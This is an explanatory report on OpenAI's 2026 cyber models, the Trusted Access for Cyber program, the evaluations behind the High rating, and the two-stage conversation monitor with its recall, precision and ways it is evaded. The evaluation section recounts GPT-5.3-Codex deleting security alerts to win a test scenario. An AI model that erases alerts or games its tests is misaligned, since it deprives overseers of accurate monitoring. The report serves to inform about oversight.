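# GPT-5.4-Cyber and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program

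## What OpenAI announced on April 14, 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

GPT-5.4-Cyber is an AI model for computer-security work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made it by further training its general-purpose model GPT-5.4 to refuse fewer security requests, and released it to vetted users on April 14, 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), also said the company was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), the program it had begun in February to decide who gets such access, to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. A defender here is anyone whose work is to protect software, systems or data, from a lone researcher to a government agency. Individuals could apply by verifying their identity on the ChatGPT site, and companies through their OpenAI representative, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model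 for vetted security pros* (2026) reported the same day. OpenAI limited the new model to the program's highest tiers, which at first meant vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. US government agencies could not yet use it, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI's rival Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public because of its hacking ability and shared with roughly 40 organizations.

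The software developer Simon Willison (2026) called the announcement "difficult to follow". It is confusing partly because it covers two kinds of access with different requirements. Anyone who passes the program's basic check gets the models that OpenAI already sells, with looser safeguards on security topics. GPT-5.4-Cyber is a separate model that requires a further application.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

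A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets a person do something they should not be able to do. OpenAI later used the example of a vulnerability in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, that let outsiders run their own commands on a website's server. It is listed as CVE-2025-55182 in the public catalog of known flaws. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses such a flaw. Security workers often write a small exploit, called a "proof of concept", to show that a flaw is real or to check that a repair works. A "zero-day" is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so called because the maker has had no days to repair it.

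The repair is a patch, a corrected version of the software. It protects only the machines it is installed on, and getting it onto them can take a while. Marcus Fowler, who runs the security company Darktrace Federal, told SecureWorld that an organization has to develop the patch, test it and roll it out, often with too few people and on systems that must keep running. A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old version with the new one to find the flaw, then target everyone who has not yet updated.

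Penetration testing is breaking into a system with its owner's permission, to find the weak points before someone else does. The tester may use the same exploits a criminal would, so no one can tell from the code alone whether the owner gave permission.

### How a model declines a request

Companies first train a model on an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round of training on chosen examples that changes how the model behaves. It can teach a model to refuse certain requests or to refuse fewer, and OpenAI used it to make GPT-5.4-Cyber refuse fewer. A model's refusal boundary is the line between what it will answer and what it declines. OpenAI calls a model with a lowered boundary on security topics "cyber-permissive".

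OpenAI runs classifiers on the messages between users and its models. A classifier is a separate program that sorts text into categories, here roughly "harmless" and "possibly dangerous". It can block an exchange even when the model itself would have answered.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026), published on May 7 with the next generation of models, shows both kinds of block. In its example, a user asks for a proof of concept for the React flaw, with documentation. On an ordinary account, the user may get a notice that the chat shows "possible cybersecurity risk", with a pointer to the TAC program. Or the model may answer but decline to write the exploit, and offer safer help instead, such as a scanner that finds affected versions. For a user in the program, the same GPT-5.5 writes a deliberately vulnerable test server, an exploit for it, and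 notes on how to fix the problem.

### Dual use

Knowledge or a request is dual use when it serves defense and attack equally well. Most security work is dual use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model released that February, lists penetration testing, vulnerability research, large-scale scanning, malware analysis and threat intelligence as vital defensive work whose techniques can also be used to do harm.

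OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example request "find vulnerabilities in my code". Suppose the code is an open-source library, which anyone can download. One of its maintainers might submit it to find and fix flaws, while a thief might submit the same code with the same request because a bank relies on the library. The correct answer in both cases is the same list of flaws. The difference appears afterwards, outside the conversation, when the maintainer writes a patch and the thief writes an exploit.

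Honest wording doesn't help much either. An honest researcher who looks for flaws in other people's products to report them would have to ask about someone else's code, and that request looks worse than the thief's. So a filter that checks only the wording must either allow both requests or block both. OpenAI acknowledged that its restrictions had caused "friction for good-faith work".

OpenAI lists stealing credentials as a clearly malicious request that its models should refuse. But even requests that look like attacks can be ambiguous. In a second sample from May, the user asks for a test of the React exploit against a live web address, using a command that only prints the system's name and version. This is a routine step in a penetration test and a routine first step in a criminal break-in, and the user doesn't say who owns the server. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 declined, even for a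 user in the program, and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the permissive version, built the attack and used it to break into a test service.

If the text can't settle the matter, OpenAI needs other evidence. It argued in April that risk depends on the model, the user, the "trust signals" around that user and the level of access. The whole program is based on this reasoning. Its obvious limit is that an identity check establishes who is asking but gives only indirect evidence of why. A verified employee can have bad intentions, and a criminal can take over a verified account. Still, OpenAI can hold users accountable if it knows their real names, and can judge them by their record of past use.

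That record is why zero data retention (ZDR) matters here. With ZDR, OpenAI does not keep a customer's prompts and answers. A security firm has good reason to want this, because its prompts may describe a client's unfixed flaws. But it leaves OpenAI with less information for judging an ambiguous request. The company warned that access to its permissive models "may come with limitations" for ZDR customers, particularly those who reach the models through another company's platform, where OpenAI may not be able to see the user, the setting or the purpose. It did not specify the limitations.

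### OpenAI's cyber work before 2026

Much of the April announcement describes earlier work, beginning in 2023. That year OpenAI opened a $1 million Cybersecurity Grant Program, which offered funding in increments of $10,000 as money or as credit for using its models. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) are dated June 1. The company suggested projects such as automatic patching, decoys to trap intruders, and help for people who reverse-engineer malware, and it would not consider offensive-security projects. So OpenAI was already deciding which dual-use work to support, but it judged each project by its stated purpose, which a person could review without time pressure.

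By June 2024 the program had received more than 600 applications, according to OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024). A group at Boston University was working on language models that find and fix flaws in code. Another, at the University of California, Santa Cruz, was studying autonomous software agents that respond to network intruders. Researchers at MIT were trying models on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string. In February 2026 OpenAI committed a further $10 million in credits, ten times the original fund.

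One aim of the grants was to find ways to measure how good models are at security work, and OpenAI dates its own first cyber evaluations to 2023 as well. In December of that year, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. This is the company's policy for rating dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards each rating requires. Cybersecurity was one of the four kinds of risk it covered, according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*. The ratings that matter for the events of 2026 are High cyber capability, which means a model removes existing bottlenecks to running cyberattacks at scale, and Critical, the rating above it.

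In 2025, OpenAI introduced dedicated monitoring for malicious cyber activity alongside its coding model GPT-5-Codex, according to the company's *Building more with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2025). By November, it had disrupted some operations that tried to misuse its models, but had seen no meaningful rise in abuse at scale.

The models were improving quickly, though. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 10, 2025) gives capture-the-flag scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. SiliconANGLE presented these figures as part of the April announcement, when even the newer one was three model generations old. OpenAI said it would now plan as though each new model could be High, and promised a trusted access program "soon". It was also testing Aardvark, an agent that scans code for vulnerabilities and proposes patches. Aardvark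 began a product line called Codex Security, which by OpenAI's count had helped fix more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities by April.

GPT-5.2, the first model to get safety training specifically about cyber misuse, followed a day later. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the goal was to give as much help as possible with education and ordinary security questions while refusing practical guidance on making malware, stealing credentials or chaining exploits. The model followed this policy significantly more often than its two predecessors on test requests kept out of the training data. The training also made answers to harmless security requests very slightly less concrete, and had a slightly larger effect on answers to high-risk dual-use requests. OpenAI considered both effects small, but some of the users who got vaguer answers were the defenders the access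 program was meant to help.

According to the same report, GPT-5.2 was well short of High in cybersecurity and had no "plausible chance" of reaching it. Eight weeks later, OpenAI released a model and could not rule out that it had reached High.

### The main events of 2026

- February 5: OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treats as High in cybersecurity, and starts TAC as a pilot.
- March 5: GPT-5.4 becomes the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).
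- April 7: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from the public.
- April 14: OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber and widens TAC.
- April 21: OpenAI demonstrates GPT-5.4-Cyber in Washington.
- About April 23: OpenAI releases GPT-5.5.
- Late April: OpenAI publishes an action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, covered on April 29 in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026).
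- May 7: OpenAI offers a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure.
- May 11: OpenAI launches Daybreak, the new name for its cyber defense offering, the subject of Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos*.
- June 22: The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber arrives with OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026).
- August 7: OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development.
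- August 10: OpenAI divides Daybreak into two access levels, Blue and Red, and adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, as set out in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).
- September 3: OpenAI commits $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support for essential services, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).
- November 5: OpenAI introduces *GPT-6 Cyber*, which it rates Critical and opens first to selected Daybreak Red customers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026).

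## February and March 2026: OpenAI's models pass its cyber risk threshold

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and gave GPT-5.4 the same rating in March. It had predicted in November 2025 that models would soon reach that level, and in December it described GPT-5.2-Codex as "very capable" in cybersecurity but still short of High. OpenAI later made GPT-5.4-Cyber from GPT-5.4, so the scores from February and March also give a rough idea of the skills that vetted users would be working with.

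### What High means

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version in force that winter, covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model has High cyber capability if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating a whole operation against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that are useful in real attacks.

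The bottlenecks are skilled people, time and money. A group with three good hackers can only break into so many companies at once. If a model does the hackers' work, the group can attack many more targets with techniques that already exist, and OpenAI worries that this would upset the present balance between attackers and defenders. (Attacks of a new kind, with no precedent, are the concern of the Critical rating.)

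The definition leaves a lot to judgment, including what counts as "reasonably hardened." In December 2025 OpenAI described a High model more concretely, as one that can develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. Assisting is a lower bar than automating, so a model might meet the December description without clearly meeting the framework's definition.

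To get from the definition to something testable, OpenAI looked at past incidents in which attackers had caused severe harm by either route. It found that every one had demanded three skills:

- finding advanced exploits that work on real targets
- automating an attack from end to end, in pursuit of a goal
- operating consistently, so that the attacker can scale up the damage or avoid discovery

OpenAI tests the first skill with professional capture-the-flag puzzles, the second with a cyber range (a simulated computer network), and the third with CVE-Bench, a public benchmark.

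### Why OpenAI chose High without proof

OpenAI sets a warning score for each test in advance, which it calls a canary threshold. Its internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the scores and any other evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, had fallen short because it wasn't consistent enough.

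OpenAI considers excellent results on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for rating a model High, because the tests are easier than attacking a defended network. It said that it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, but that it would apply the safeguards anyway because it could not rule that out. It used the same reasoning for GPT-5.4.

Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could have asked for a "deep dive", such as a trial by human experts or an expensive outside study, before deciding. The blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, praised the company for not holding out for certainty: "If you don't know that it isn't High, then it is High." This caution also makes technical sense. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better prompts and better tools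 to run it with.

### Puzzles and web applications

The capture-the-flag set consists of public challenges that an in-house expert judged to need professional-level skill. The model has to attack a web application or a running program, break a cipher, or reverse engineer a binary, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Each solution must chain at least two steps and take more than copying a textbook example. OpenAI gives the model a Linux computer with common hacking tools installed.

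GPT-5.4 scored 88.23% on this set. OpenAI had raised the rating with GPT-5.3-Codex, which did no better on the puzzles than GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI points out that the path to each flag is laid out in advance, and that the test doesn't require the model to run a campaign, deceive anyone or react to an opponent. The 88% therefore can't show that the model can plan and carry out cyberattacks by itself, although the Bitcoin Street Journal's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated high cybersecurity threat after capture the flag tests* (2026) took it as a sign of that ability.

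CVE-Bench uses real, known vulnerabilities in open-source web applications, including online shops, content-management systems and business tools. OpenAI ran 34 of its 40 tasks because it had trouble getting the other six to work on its systems. It chose the harder of the benchmark's two settings, in which the model gets a general description of its goal but not of the flaw. It also withheld the source code, so the model had to probe each application from outside. The model got three attempts at each task, and its score is the share of all attempts that succeeded.

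On CVE-Bench, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, GPT-5.2-Codex 87% and GPT-5.4 86.27%. The benchmark has 34 tasks with three attempts at each, so these scores correspond to about 92, 89 and 88 successes out of 102. OpenAI took the three extra successes of GPT-5.3-Codex as greater consistency and "a potential indicator for Cyber High". But GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had found too inconsistent, and still passed the threshold. CVE-Bench therefore seems unlikely to have decided which models passed. OpenAI's own experts consider the web application flaws it tests relatively straightforward, and the company notes that such flaws matter less to serious attackers than flaws in operating systems.

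### The cyber range

The range was the deciding test. It has 15 scenarios, each a small simulated network with an abstract goal. To reach it, the model has to make its own plan, find the weak points and link several exploits together. GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8 of the 15 scenarios (53.33%), GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 (80%) and GPT-5.4 completed 11 (73.33%).

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex solved the Binary Exploitation scenario without help. The model had to notice that an internal web server was running a modified program, find a copy of that program elsewhere on the network, reverse engineer it and use what it learned to take over the server. Earlier models could do this only if the testers gave them the memory addresses that the exploit needed. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved Medium Command and Control, which earlier models had failed. The attack in that scenario is fairly simple, but the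 model has to send its instructions through an unreliable connection, which involves a lot of waiting and guessing.

GPT-5.3-Codex also got through some scenarios in ways OpenAI hadn't planned. In EDR Evasion, a scenario about avoiding security software, its first attempts set off so many alerts that the system blocked it from finishing. The model searched the machine, found a key in a setup log, used it to get into the system that stored the alerts, deleted them and took the flag. After OpenAI closed the hole, the model kept trying similar tricks without success, and the scenario counts as a failure in the final results. In HTTPS Oracle, the model was supposed to crack a faulty encryption setup but instead recovered a password from logging traffic. After OpenAI fixed that, the model found the intended flaw.

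GPT-5.4 failed four scenarios:

- **EDR Evasion:** break into one machine, move to another, discover there what the network's detection rules are, and then avoid triggering them. Too many alarms at once lock the model out for a while.
- **Firewall Evasion:** use a known flaw in a network service to get privileged credentials, then change the rules for what the network lets through.
- **Leaked Token:** get in by way of a poorly secured messaging service, find login credentials, and use them to move further and collect data.
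- **CA/DNS Hijacking:** forge a trusted certificate and corrupt the network's address lookups to capture traffic, then steal a key from that traffic.

GPT-5.3-Codex failed the same scenarios except Firewall Evasion, so a single scenario accounts for the gap between 80% and 73.33%. The percentages also depend on which scenarios are included. In May, OpenAI published results for 13 scenarios, leaving out two that both models had passed, which lowered their scores to 76.9% and 69.2%.

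EDR Evasion is the scenario that comes closest to having a defender, and neither model could complete it once OpenAI had closed the hole. OpenAI acknowledges that the range has no defenses or monitoring that might detect the model and remove it, and little of the clutter that builds up in a network people use, which makes the right path easier to find. The results are therefore good evidence that these models could carry out a multi-step attack on a poorly monitored network, but much weaker evidence of what they could do against the "reasonably hardened targets" in the definition.

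### How repeated attempts raise a score

OpenAI scored the three tests in different ways, and the results look more comparable than they are.

On the range, a model gets 16 tries at each scenario and passes if any one succeeds. On the puzzles, OpenAI also makes 16 runs but reports "pass@12", the chance of at least one success in 12 tries. If a model solves a puzzle 20% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance that it fails 12 in a row is 0.8^12, or about 7%, so it has about a 93% chance of solving the puzzle at least once. With 16 tries, that chance rises to about 97%. A model that succeeds in one try out of 20 would still pass a range scenario about 56% of the time.

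On CVE-Bench, the same 20% model would score 20%, because every attempt counts equally. GPT-5.4's 88.23% on the puzzles and 86.27% on CVE-Bench are thus nearly the same number for quite different achievements. (OpenAI also says that it takes pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", which may make the puzzle score more generous still.)

The benefit of retries depends on how a model's successes are spread across tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested GPT-5.4 on its own expert-level tasks, and OpenAI reported the results in April. The model scored 52.4% with one try and 71.4% with five, both with error margins of nearly 20 points. If it had had a 52.4% chance of solving every task on each try, five tries would have raised the score to about 98%. Evidently the model solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, and extra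 tries help only with the tasks in between.

Scoring a model on the best of many attempts is reasonable when failed attempts have no consequences. An attacker with a copy of the target software can practice on it repeatedly and needs only one exploit that works. On a live network, each failed attempt may raise an alarm. OpenAI gives this as one reason for measuring consistency. The other is that a model that fails often costs more to run.

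### Irregular's tests

The security company Irregular tested both models for OpenAI before their release. One suite has "atomic" challenges, each covering a single skill in attacking networks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, or evading detection. The other, CyScenarioBench, has longer operations in which the model has to plan, choose between branches and recover when something goes wrong. Irregular allowed up to 1,000 steps per challenge. GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes violated its instructions by asking for hints or giving up, and Irregular then made it continue.

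| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex (below High) | GPT-5.3-Codex (treated as High) | GPT-5.4 (treated as High) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: cyber range | 53.33% | 80% | 73.33% |
| OpenAI: CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% | 86.27% |
| Irregular: network attack | 68% | 86% | 88% |
| Irregular: vulnerability research and exploitation | 75% | 72% | 73% |
| Irregular: evasion | 52% | 53% | 48% |

Irregular's *Model Evaluation* concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex was "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. That fits poorly with the new rating, since OpenAI had put GPT-5.2 well below High in December. On Irregular's challenges, GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.3-Codex at attacking networks (100% against 86%) and at vulnerability research (80% against 72%). The comparison is rough because Irregular ran the older models with its own software and GPT-5.3-Codex with OpenAI's, but Irregular's tests didn't show the jump that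 OpenAI saw on its cyber range.

GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the 11 challenges in CyScenarioBench. According to Irregular, it often found a plausible way in but then failed to stay coherent over several stages or to adapt when an early assumption was wrong. GPT-5.4 completed five challenges and GPT-5.2 completed one. OpenAI's cyber range, by contrast, put GPT-5.4 slightly behind GPT-5.3-Codex. With 15 scenarios in the range and 11 challenges in CyScenarioBench, neither test can rank two similar models with much confidence. GPT-5.4's five completions also look less impressive when retries are counted, because its average success rate over all attempts was 11%, or 9% by the figure OpenAI gave in April.

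Irregular judged in *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model would help moderately skilled operators most, and experts only on narrow, well-defined subtasks. It found the model weaker on long operations and under time pressure, and so less useful in real attacks where the intruder has to stay hidden, which is consistent with the evasion score of 48%. Irregular described the High rating of both models as a "conservative deployment posture", and said its results measure how well a model assists with reasoning, not how well it would do in a real attack.

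### Scores that later models overtook

These figures are a baseline for early 2026 and were soon surpassed. GPT-5.5, released in late April, completed 14 of the 15 range scenarios, including EDR Evasion. It did so well on the puzzles that OpenAI didn't think it necessary to run them on the stronger Pro version. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 98% on network attack and 92% on vulnerability research, but only 54% on evasion, and it completed 7 of the 11 CyScenarioBench challenges.

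In May, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, its quick model for everyday use, closely matched GPT-5.4 on the cyber tests. OpenAI ran those tests with more reasoning effort than ordinary users get, so the results reflect the model's maximum ability. Even so, skills like GPT-5.4's appeared in an everyday model after about two months.

For *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular also added a harder suite that uses real, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no prepared route to success. By November, OpenAI had a cyber model that it rated Critical.

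### What the rating required of OpenAI

Under the framework, a High cyber rating requires OpenAI to have security controls in place, and to have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to customers. The framework also lists safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its makers' intentions) for any large-scale use of the model inside the company. That last requirement led to a dispute in February.

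The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its safety framework required, and so had broken SB 53, a California law that holds AI developers to their own published safety policies. In the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI had already called the framework's wording ambiguous. OpenAI said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

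The phrase appears in the framework's description of the risk, but the requirement next to it has no such condition, which favors the critics' reading. thezvi added that OpenAI's reading would not clear the company, because it admitted that it could not rule out a high level of autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. By the reasoning it had just applied to cybersecurity, it should have assumed that the model had reached that level. California's attorney general would not comment on whether there was an investigation.

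## February and March 2026: how ordinary accounts were monitored and blocked

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 to the public even though it treated both as High capability in cybersecurity. Its safeguards against misuse had to work on ordinary accounts, whose owners it knew little about. OpenAI trained the models to limit their help with some requests, ran an automated monitor over conversations, and penalized accounts that set off the monitor too often. The monitor made many mistakes, and security professionals were the most likely to be affected. Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), which started on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex, was largely a way around this problem.

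### Three classes of request

OpenAI began with the attackers it feared most: groups that run long campaigns with custom tools, for espionage, coercion, disruption or financial damage on a large scale. It separated these from everyday cybercrime, such as phishing, simple malware and opportunistic ransomware. It then sorted security requests into classes, which it used to train the models, to build the monitor and to decide which accounts its staff should look at first. The most important are these:

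- **Low-risk dual use:** requests with a legitimate or educational purpose that could plausibly help an attacker too. A shop owner might ask for a short script to check that her website locks out visitors after ten wrong passwords.
- **High-risk dual use:** complex exploitation, vulnerability research by an AI agent, large-scale scanning, or attack tools aimed at well-defended systems, as long as the request stops short of theft or damage. A hobbyist might ask the model to take apart the software in a home router, find flaws that nobody has reported, and write a working exploit for each.
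- **Harmful actions:** unauthorized or destructive acts on other people's systems, such as stealing credentials, copying out data or running malware. Someone might ask for a program that collects the saved passwords on a colleague's laptop and sends them to an outside address.

High-risk requests differ from low-risk ones mainly in skill and scale. But an action is often harmful because the person lacks permission, which the text of a request doesn't show. OpenAI lists chained exploitation (using one flaw to reach the next) as harmful, but penetration testers routinely do this for their clients. OpenAI concedes that even experts may disagree about how to label borderline cases.

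The classes also apply to single requests, but OpenAI concluded that severe risk is best judged across a whole campaign. An attacker could split a campaign into many small steps that each look low-risk. OpenAI calls this "mosaic decomposition" and describes it as under-studied. Counting flags across an account only partly addresses this, because low-risk requests aren't supposed to produce flags.

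### One request, layer by layer

Suppose the hobbyist sends the router request in February 2026, from an ordinary paid account, to GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

The model's training takes effect first. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help fully with low-risk requests and to refuse harmful ones or steer away from them. For high-risk dual-use requests, it trained the model to "safe-complete", which means answering as helpfully as possible while leaving out the risky part. For the router, the model might point out which parts of the software look weak and how to fix them, without writing the exploits.

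However, OpenAI's description is not entirely consistent. OpenAI also wrote that it had trained the model to complete dual-use requests, and that logged-in users would have the advanced capabilities by default, subject to monitoring. So the hobbyist might well get the exploits, at least the first time. Training also doesn't produce the same behavior every time. On OpenAI's test requests, GPT-5.3-Codex followed the policy more often than GPT-5.2-Codex but slightly less often than GPT-5.2. OpenAI presented the lower result against GPT-5.2 as a tradeoff for being more helpful with legitimate security work.

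The conversation monitor is separate from the model and has two stages. OpenAI had built a similar system against biological risks for an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent. The first stage is a small, fast classifier that checks only whether a message is about cybersecurity. A request to change the colors on a web page should go no further. The router request goes on to the second stage, a reasoning monitor, which is a language model that compares the exchange with OpenAI's classes and picks the one that fits, if any. It checks the user's prompt, the commands that the monitored model runs, and the answer. Presumably OpenAI split the work this way because having a reasoning model check every message would be slow and expensive.

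The reasoning monitor should class the router request as high-risk dual use. If the request was made to GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could send it to GPT-5.2, a less capable model, instead. It could also record a strike against the account or pass the case to the staff who look for signs of advanced attackers.

Strikes add up over time. OpenAI runs further automated analysis on flagged sessions, and a person reviews them in certain high-risk cases. The review covers the potential real-world harm of the account's activity and the user's apparent intent. OpenAI may then send a warning, restrict the account's access to advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. It prohibits all malicious activity, and may also act against high-risk dual use if it sees signs of bad intent or a pattern of escalation.

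Users could lose the advanced capabilities even without any such signs, because OpenAI required people who often made high-risk requests to verify their identity through TAC to keep access. The hobbyist who takes apart one router might never notice this rule, but someone who does the same job every day would soon have to verify.

A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models may send thousands of customers' requests through a single account, which makes it harder to penalize only the person responsible. OpenAI lets such companies attach a "safety identifier", a label for each end user, so that it can act against one person. By the autumn, under its *Cybersecurity checks* rules for software that calls its models directly, OpenAI might temporarily cut off an entire organization that didn't use these labels if suspicious activity passed a threshold. If the organization did use them, OpenAI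 might cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Customers who thought OpenAI had made a mistake could contact support to regain access before a seven-day period ended.

OpenAI called account penalties "a relatively coarse-grained tool" and expected them to affect important and valuable work. It gave this as its reason for starting TAC on the first day. The program covered penetration testing, vulnerability research and exploitation, malware analysis, cryptographic research and testing whether security software can detect an attack. Much of this work is high-risk and dual-use. Members who frequently asked for help with harmful actions could still lose access.

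### How often the monitor was right

Two measures describe the accuracy of a monitor like this:

- **Recall** is the share of all risky messages that the monitor flags. Low recall means that it misses a lot.
- **Precision** is the share of all flagged messages that are really risky. Low precision means many false alarms.

A monitor that flagged everything would have perfect recall and terrible precision. One that flagged only the single most obvious attack would have perfect precision and hardly any recall. OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on a deliberately difficult set of messages, counting both high-risk dual use and harmful actions as risky:

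| What the monitor checked | Recall | Precision | False alarms in every 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% | about 63 |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% | about 76 |

On this set, the monitor missed more than a fifth of the risky prompts, and about three out of four of its flags on answers were wrong.

The test set included attacks that had evaded an earlier version of the monitor and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Cybersecurity experts labeled each example by hand. Everyday messages are mostly easier to classify, so the monitor probably made far fewer mistakes per message in normal use. But risky messages are likely to be much rarer there than in a test set built around them, which lowers precision.

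Suppose users send 1,000,000 messages about security, of which 1% are high-risk, and the monitor catches 88.8% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The 88.8% recall figure comes from OpenAI, and the other numbers are invented.

- High-risk messages: 1% of 1,000,000 = 10,000
- Correct flags: 88.8% of 10,000 = 8,880
- Other messages: 1,000,000 − 10,000 = 990,000
- False flags: 5% of 990,000 = 49,500
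- Precision: 8,880 ÷ (8,880 + 49,500) = about 15%

Because the 5% error rate applies to 990,000 harmless messages, false flags outnumber correct ones by more than five to one. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless messages, precision would rise to about 47%. If one message in a thousand were high-risk and the error rate stayed at 5%, precision would fall below 2%. Precision on live traffic therefore depends heavily on how rare high-risk messages are, which we can't learn from the test set.

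The false alarms would also be spread unevenly. At the hypothetical 5% error rate, a developer who sends 100 harmless security messages in a week can expect about five false flags, while someone who sends two will probably get none. Someone whose ordinary work looks like an attack would get even more. An account flagged many times in a short period may therefore belong to an attacker or to a busy defender.

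Correct flags can also interrupt legitimate work, so low precision is only part of the problem for defenders. If a security researcher asks for an exploit to test a client's system, the request is high-risk dual use, so flagging it is correct under OpenAI's rules and counts as a success in the precision figure.

The first stage also misses some messages. OpenAI set the fast classifier to catch at least 90% of security content. If it caught exactly 90%, and the content it missed was as risky as the rest, the two stages together would catch about 80% of risky answers on the difficult set (0.9 × 0.888). The real loss may be smaller, since obvious attacks are also easy to recognize as security content.

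OpenAI said it had chosen high recall "even at a cost of reduced precision", and that its safeguards would sometimes block low-risk use by accident. This choice is reasonable if one missed attack could do enormous damage, the kind of harm the High rating is about. But false alarms make the safeguards less effective, because reviewers have to search through them for the real attackers. OpenAI acknowledged that this "needle-in-a-haystack" problem could delay the discovery of malicious users.

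Red teams (testers who act as attackers) and AISI both found ways to get past the monitor. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable because these methods would be hard to find, anyone who used one would still be subject to detection and penalties, and it expected to fix publicly known methods quickly with help from its bug bounty program. But detection after the fact depends largely on flags from the same monitor, so a message that gets past it may never be reviewed.

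### From a weaker model to blocked messages

In February, once OpenAI had marked an account as suspicious, it could reroute all of that account's requests to GPT-5.2, including those unrelated to security. A developer who had paid for the newest coding model then got an older one.

It is also unclear how much this reduced the risk. GPT-5.2 was much worse at long attacks, completing 47% of the scenarios on OpenAI's cyber range, against 80% for GPT-5.3-Codex. But it had done better than the newer model on two of the three individual skills that Irregular tested, so an attacker who needed help with one step at a time might not have lost much.

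With GPT-5.4, released on March 5, OpenAI stopped moving users to a weaker model for cybersecurity reasons. It now blocked individual messages when its classifiers saw a high risk of harmful intent. These blocks are asynchronous, meaning that the check runs alongside the answer and doesn't hold it up. The user may therefore see the beginning of an answer before the block arrives. (OpenAI later warned developers that the error could appear in the middle of a streamed reply.)

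Whether a user met these blocks depended on the product and on the kind of customer:

- **OpenAI kept no messages, and the customer had not joined TAC:** classifiers blocked high-risk security content message by message.
- **OpenAI kept the messages:** it monitored use and penalized malicious users afterwards.

The difference makes sense because OpenAI can review a conversation later only if it has stored it. Its staff can then read the conversation, compare it with the account's history and decide whether to act. Under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI has to decide immediately. Its rules for GPT-5.4 therefore allowed for human review only where it kept the data.

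As a result, a security firm that used ZDR to protect its clients' secrets could have an exploit request blocked, while an unverified individual with an ordinary account might get an answer to the same request and face questions later, if at all. The firm could avoid the message blocks by joining TAC, which made the program close to a requirement for customers like this.

OpenAI also added thresholds for the amount of high-risk content on an account, and exceeding them could lead to review and penalties. It kept the three classes of request and the two-stage monitor, and changed the training to discourage unnecessary refusals and answers full of warnings.

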